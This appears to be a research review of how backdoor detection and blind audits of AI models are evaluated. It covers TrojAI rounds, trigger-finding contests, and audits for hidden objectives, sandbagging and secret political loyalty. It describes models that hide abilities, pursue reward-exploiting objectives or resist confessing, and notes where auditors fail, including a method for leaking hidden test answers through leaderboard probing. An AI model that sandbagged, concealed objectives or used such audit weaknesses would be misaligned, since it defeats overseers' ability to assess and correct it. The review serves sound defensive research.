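The practice models revealed a lot about the hidden ones because both had the same kinds of backdoors. One early round had 1,104 practice models for a test set of 144. Some detectors did well in their own round but poorly on models from the rounds before and after it, even though all three rounds involved image classifiers. NIST later released far fewer practice models, in some cases just one clean and one poisoned, to encourage more general methods.

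Hidden models can also share a property that nobody thinks of as a clue. In a 2024 round on language models, NIST included a poisoned model only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. Four teams' detectors separated the hidden clean and poisoned models perfectly, although the test set had only 12 models. When the evaluators then tried these detectors on models with less reliable triggers, performance varied widely and in the worst case was about as good as guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, the same change made little difference.

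Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger was harder than detecting one. TrojAI scored removal as follows:

fidelity = share of the attack's success removed × share of general ability kept

In one snapshot of the language-model leaderboard, the best entry scored 0.52 and NIST's example program scored 0.45. A score of 0.52 is modest, because clean models get full marks for the first factor, so a program that changed nothing would score 1 on each of them.

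The entrants in a smaller 2024 contest can be compared directly with a party that knew the triggers. In *Competition Report*, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) planted a different trigger in each of five copies of Llama-2-7B. Each model complied with harmful requests when its trigger was added to the end. Entrants received all five models and a program that rates how safe an answer is. They knew what the backdoor did, where the trigger went, and that the triggers they submitted had to be 5 to 15 tokens long. A month before the deadline, the organisers also told them that the planted triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English.

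The score is the sum of the average safety ratings for the five models, so a lower score means a more effective trigger. The last column shows how much of the true triggers' effect each entry achieved.

| Strings added to the requests | Score | Share of the true effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 0% |
| Third-placed team's | −20.4 | 65% |
| Second-placed team's | −29.7 | 84% |
| Winning team's | −33.4 | 91% |
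| True triggers | −37.7 | 100% |

The winners came within 4.3 points of the party that knew the triggers. But all five models came from the same original, so the top two teams could compare them and look for tokens whose internal representation had changed unusually in one model. Rando and colleagues point out that a defender is unlikely to have several related models, and ask for methods that work without them. The hint that some triggers were readable also helped. For one model, the second-placed team found only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" through its comparison, then guessed the missing pieces and submitted "GlobalWarmingIsReal", which lacked only the final exclamation mark.

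A defender can find a string that produces the hidden behavior without finding the true trigger, and blocking that string would leave the true trigger working. For one model, the winners' string was more effective than the true trigger and shared no tokens with it. The pattern was stronger in the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, where entrants knew the exact outputs that the hidden triggers produced. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), many entrants found strings that produced those outputs almost every time, but the best similarity to the true triggers was about 0.17, compared with 0.14 for random guesses.

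Other contests have given entrants very different amounts of help. In a European Space Agency contest with 45 poisoned forecasting models, entrants received a clean version of the model and knew the trigger's size and basic effect, according to *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026). In a 2026 challenge, the trading firm Jane Street said only that a specific way of prompting each model would cause dramatically different behaviour, as quoted in *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*. According to an entrant's account, *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, three people fully solved one of the three main models, and nobody fully solved the other two. The contests differed in too many ways to show how much the missing information mattered.

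### Blind audits

In a blind audit, one team plants a flaw in a model and another investigates it without knowing what the flaw is. Marks and colleagues introduced such a protocol for language models in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The planted flaw was a hidden objective to exploit weaknesses in the scoring used to train the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four blinded teams discovered it.

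The UK AI Security Institute later ran a stricter version. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether auditors could recognise sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. It gave some models harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives, so that the auditors could not succeed just by spotting an altered model. The auditors knew what kind of flaw to look for but not which models had it or how the red team had trained them. A referee enforced the rules, including a ban on comparing the models with each other. That ban removed the advantage the top two teams had in the Rando contest.

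The auditors prepared most of their methods in advance and then had 160 person-hours with the models. They judged one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models, and the only model they recommended for use was a sandbagger. In a second phase, with 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models, they judged two of the five correctly. Their most useful technique was to train a model on one correct answer and see whether its performance jumped. The training restored the full abilities of both sandbagging models in later tests, but it also improved some honest ones, so a jump did not prove sandbagging.

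Several other techniques looked promising once the auditors knew the answers, but Taylor and colleagues do not count this as strong evidence that the auditors could have won. Auditors under time pressure can try only a few methods and settings, and they cannot tell which to trust without the answers, so picking the best technique afterwards is a form of oracle selection.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) measured the value of advance knowledge more directly by auditing the same models at five levels of it. The models secretly favoured a particular politician in narrow circumstances. Five techniques based on fixed prompts found nothing when the auditor knew only that a model might have a hidden objective or a secret loyalty, even when the auditor was also told the circumstances that activated it. When the auditor knew the politician's name instead,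 the best result for any technique and model was 17%. With both facts, an automated auditor drew out the behaviour more often, but it also got loyal-looking answers from models that had no such training, so knowing exactly what to look for can produce false positives.

A person can take part in a given audit only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced human auditors with an AI agent that starts afresh each time. Their benchmark has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and the agent succeeds if any of its ten guesses is right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat access and in 58.0% with the best additional tool.

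The agent did not know the answers, but the people who built its tools knew some of them. They tuned the tools on 12 of the models, covering six of the behaviours, and the reported results include some of these models. All 12 had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. Tools that read the model's internal activity helped on some models with the weaker training, but on average they did slightly worse than plain chat on models with the stronger kind. This may be because the stronger training makes models harder to audit, or because the tools were tuned only on models with the weaker kind.

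### Leaks, ageing and artificial flaws

A hidden test set becomes less secret each time the organisers report a score. Suppose it contains 100 models and the leaderboard shows how many a detector got right. A team submits a program that calls every model clean, then one that changes only the answer for model 1. The score rises if model 1 has a backdoor and falls if it is clean. Repeating this for the other models would reveal every answer in about 50 days at two submissions a day, even though the program cannot detect a backdoor. An honest team can unintentionally fit its detector to the test set by keeping whatever changes happen to raise its score.

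*The Ladder* (2015) proposes a leaderboard that reports a new score only when it is significantly better than the team's previous best, so that changing one answer at a time would reveal nothing. But *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) showed that a determined entrant can still extract information, because each new best score reveals something about the hidden data. Organisers can check for this with a second hidden set that they rarely use. When Reese and colleagues compared the two hidden sets in one TrojAI round, the detectors they examined did not do significantly better on the test set than on the holdout set. Many did better on the practice models that NIST had released, so they had adapted to those models but apparently not to the hidden ones.

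Hidden test sets also become less useful over time. Rando and colleagues, Taylor and colleagues, and Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models, which lets others build on the work but also lets future designers practise on the tests. A set that stays secret can still become outdated. For example, TrojAI's largest models had 9 billion parameters, and the programme did not cover reasoning models or AI agents.

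Planted flaws may also differ from natural ones, and it is hard to predict whether tests on them will overstate or understate how well a method works. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their narrowly trained behaviours may be easier to find than problems that emerge gradually during ordinary training. Taylor and colleagues think that models trained directly to sandbag could be harder to catch than models that do so by accident, but also easier to restore to full performance. Rando and colleagues falsified a quarter of the training data to make their backdoors strong, but an attacker trying to stay unnoticed might falsify less.

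Reese and colleagues found that even clean models can develop weaknesses that resemble backdoors, for example by learning to associate cows with grass. Detectors often mistook these for planted backdoors. To keep the two apart, NIST tried to make its models accurate and hard to fool, and left out many that fell short. Defenders who check downloaded models cannot screen them this way first, so they may get more false alarms than the competition scores suggest.
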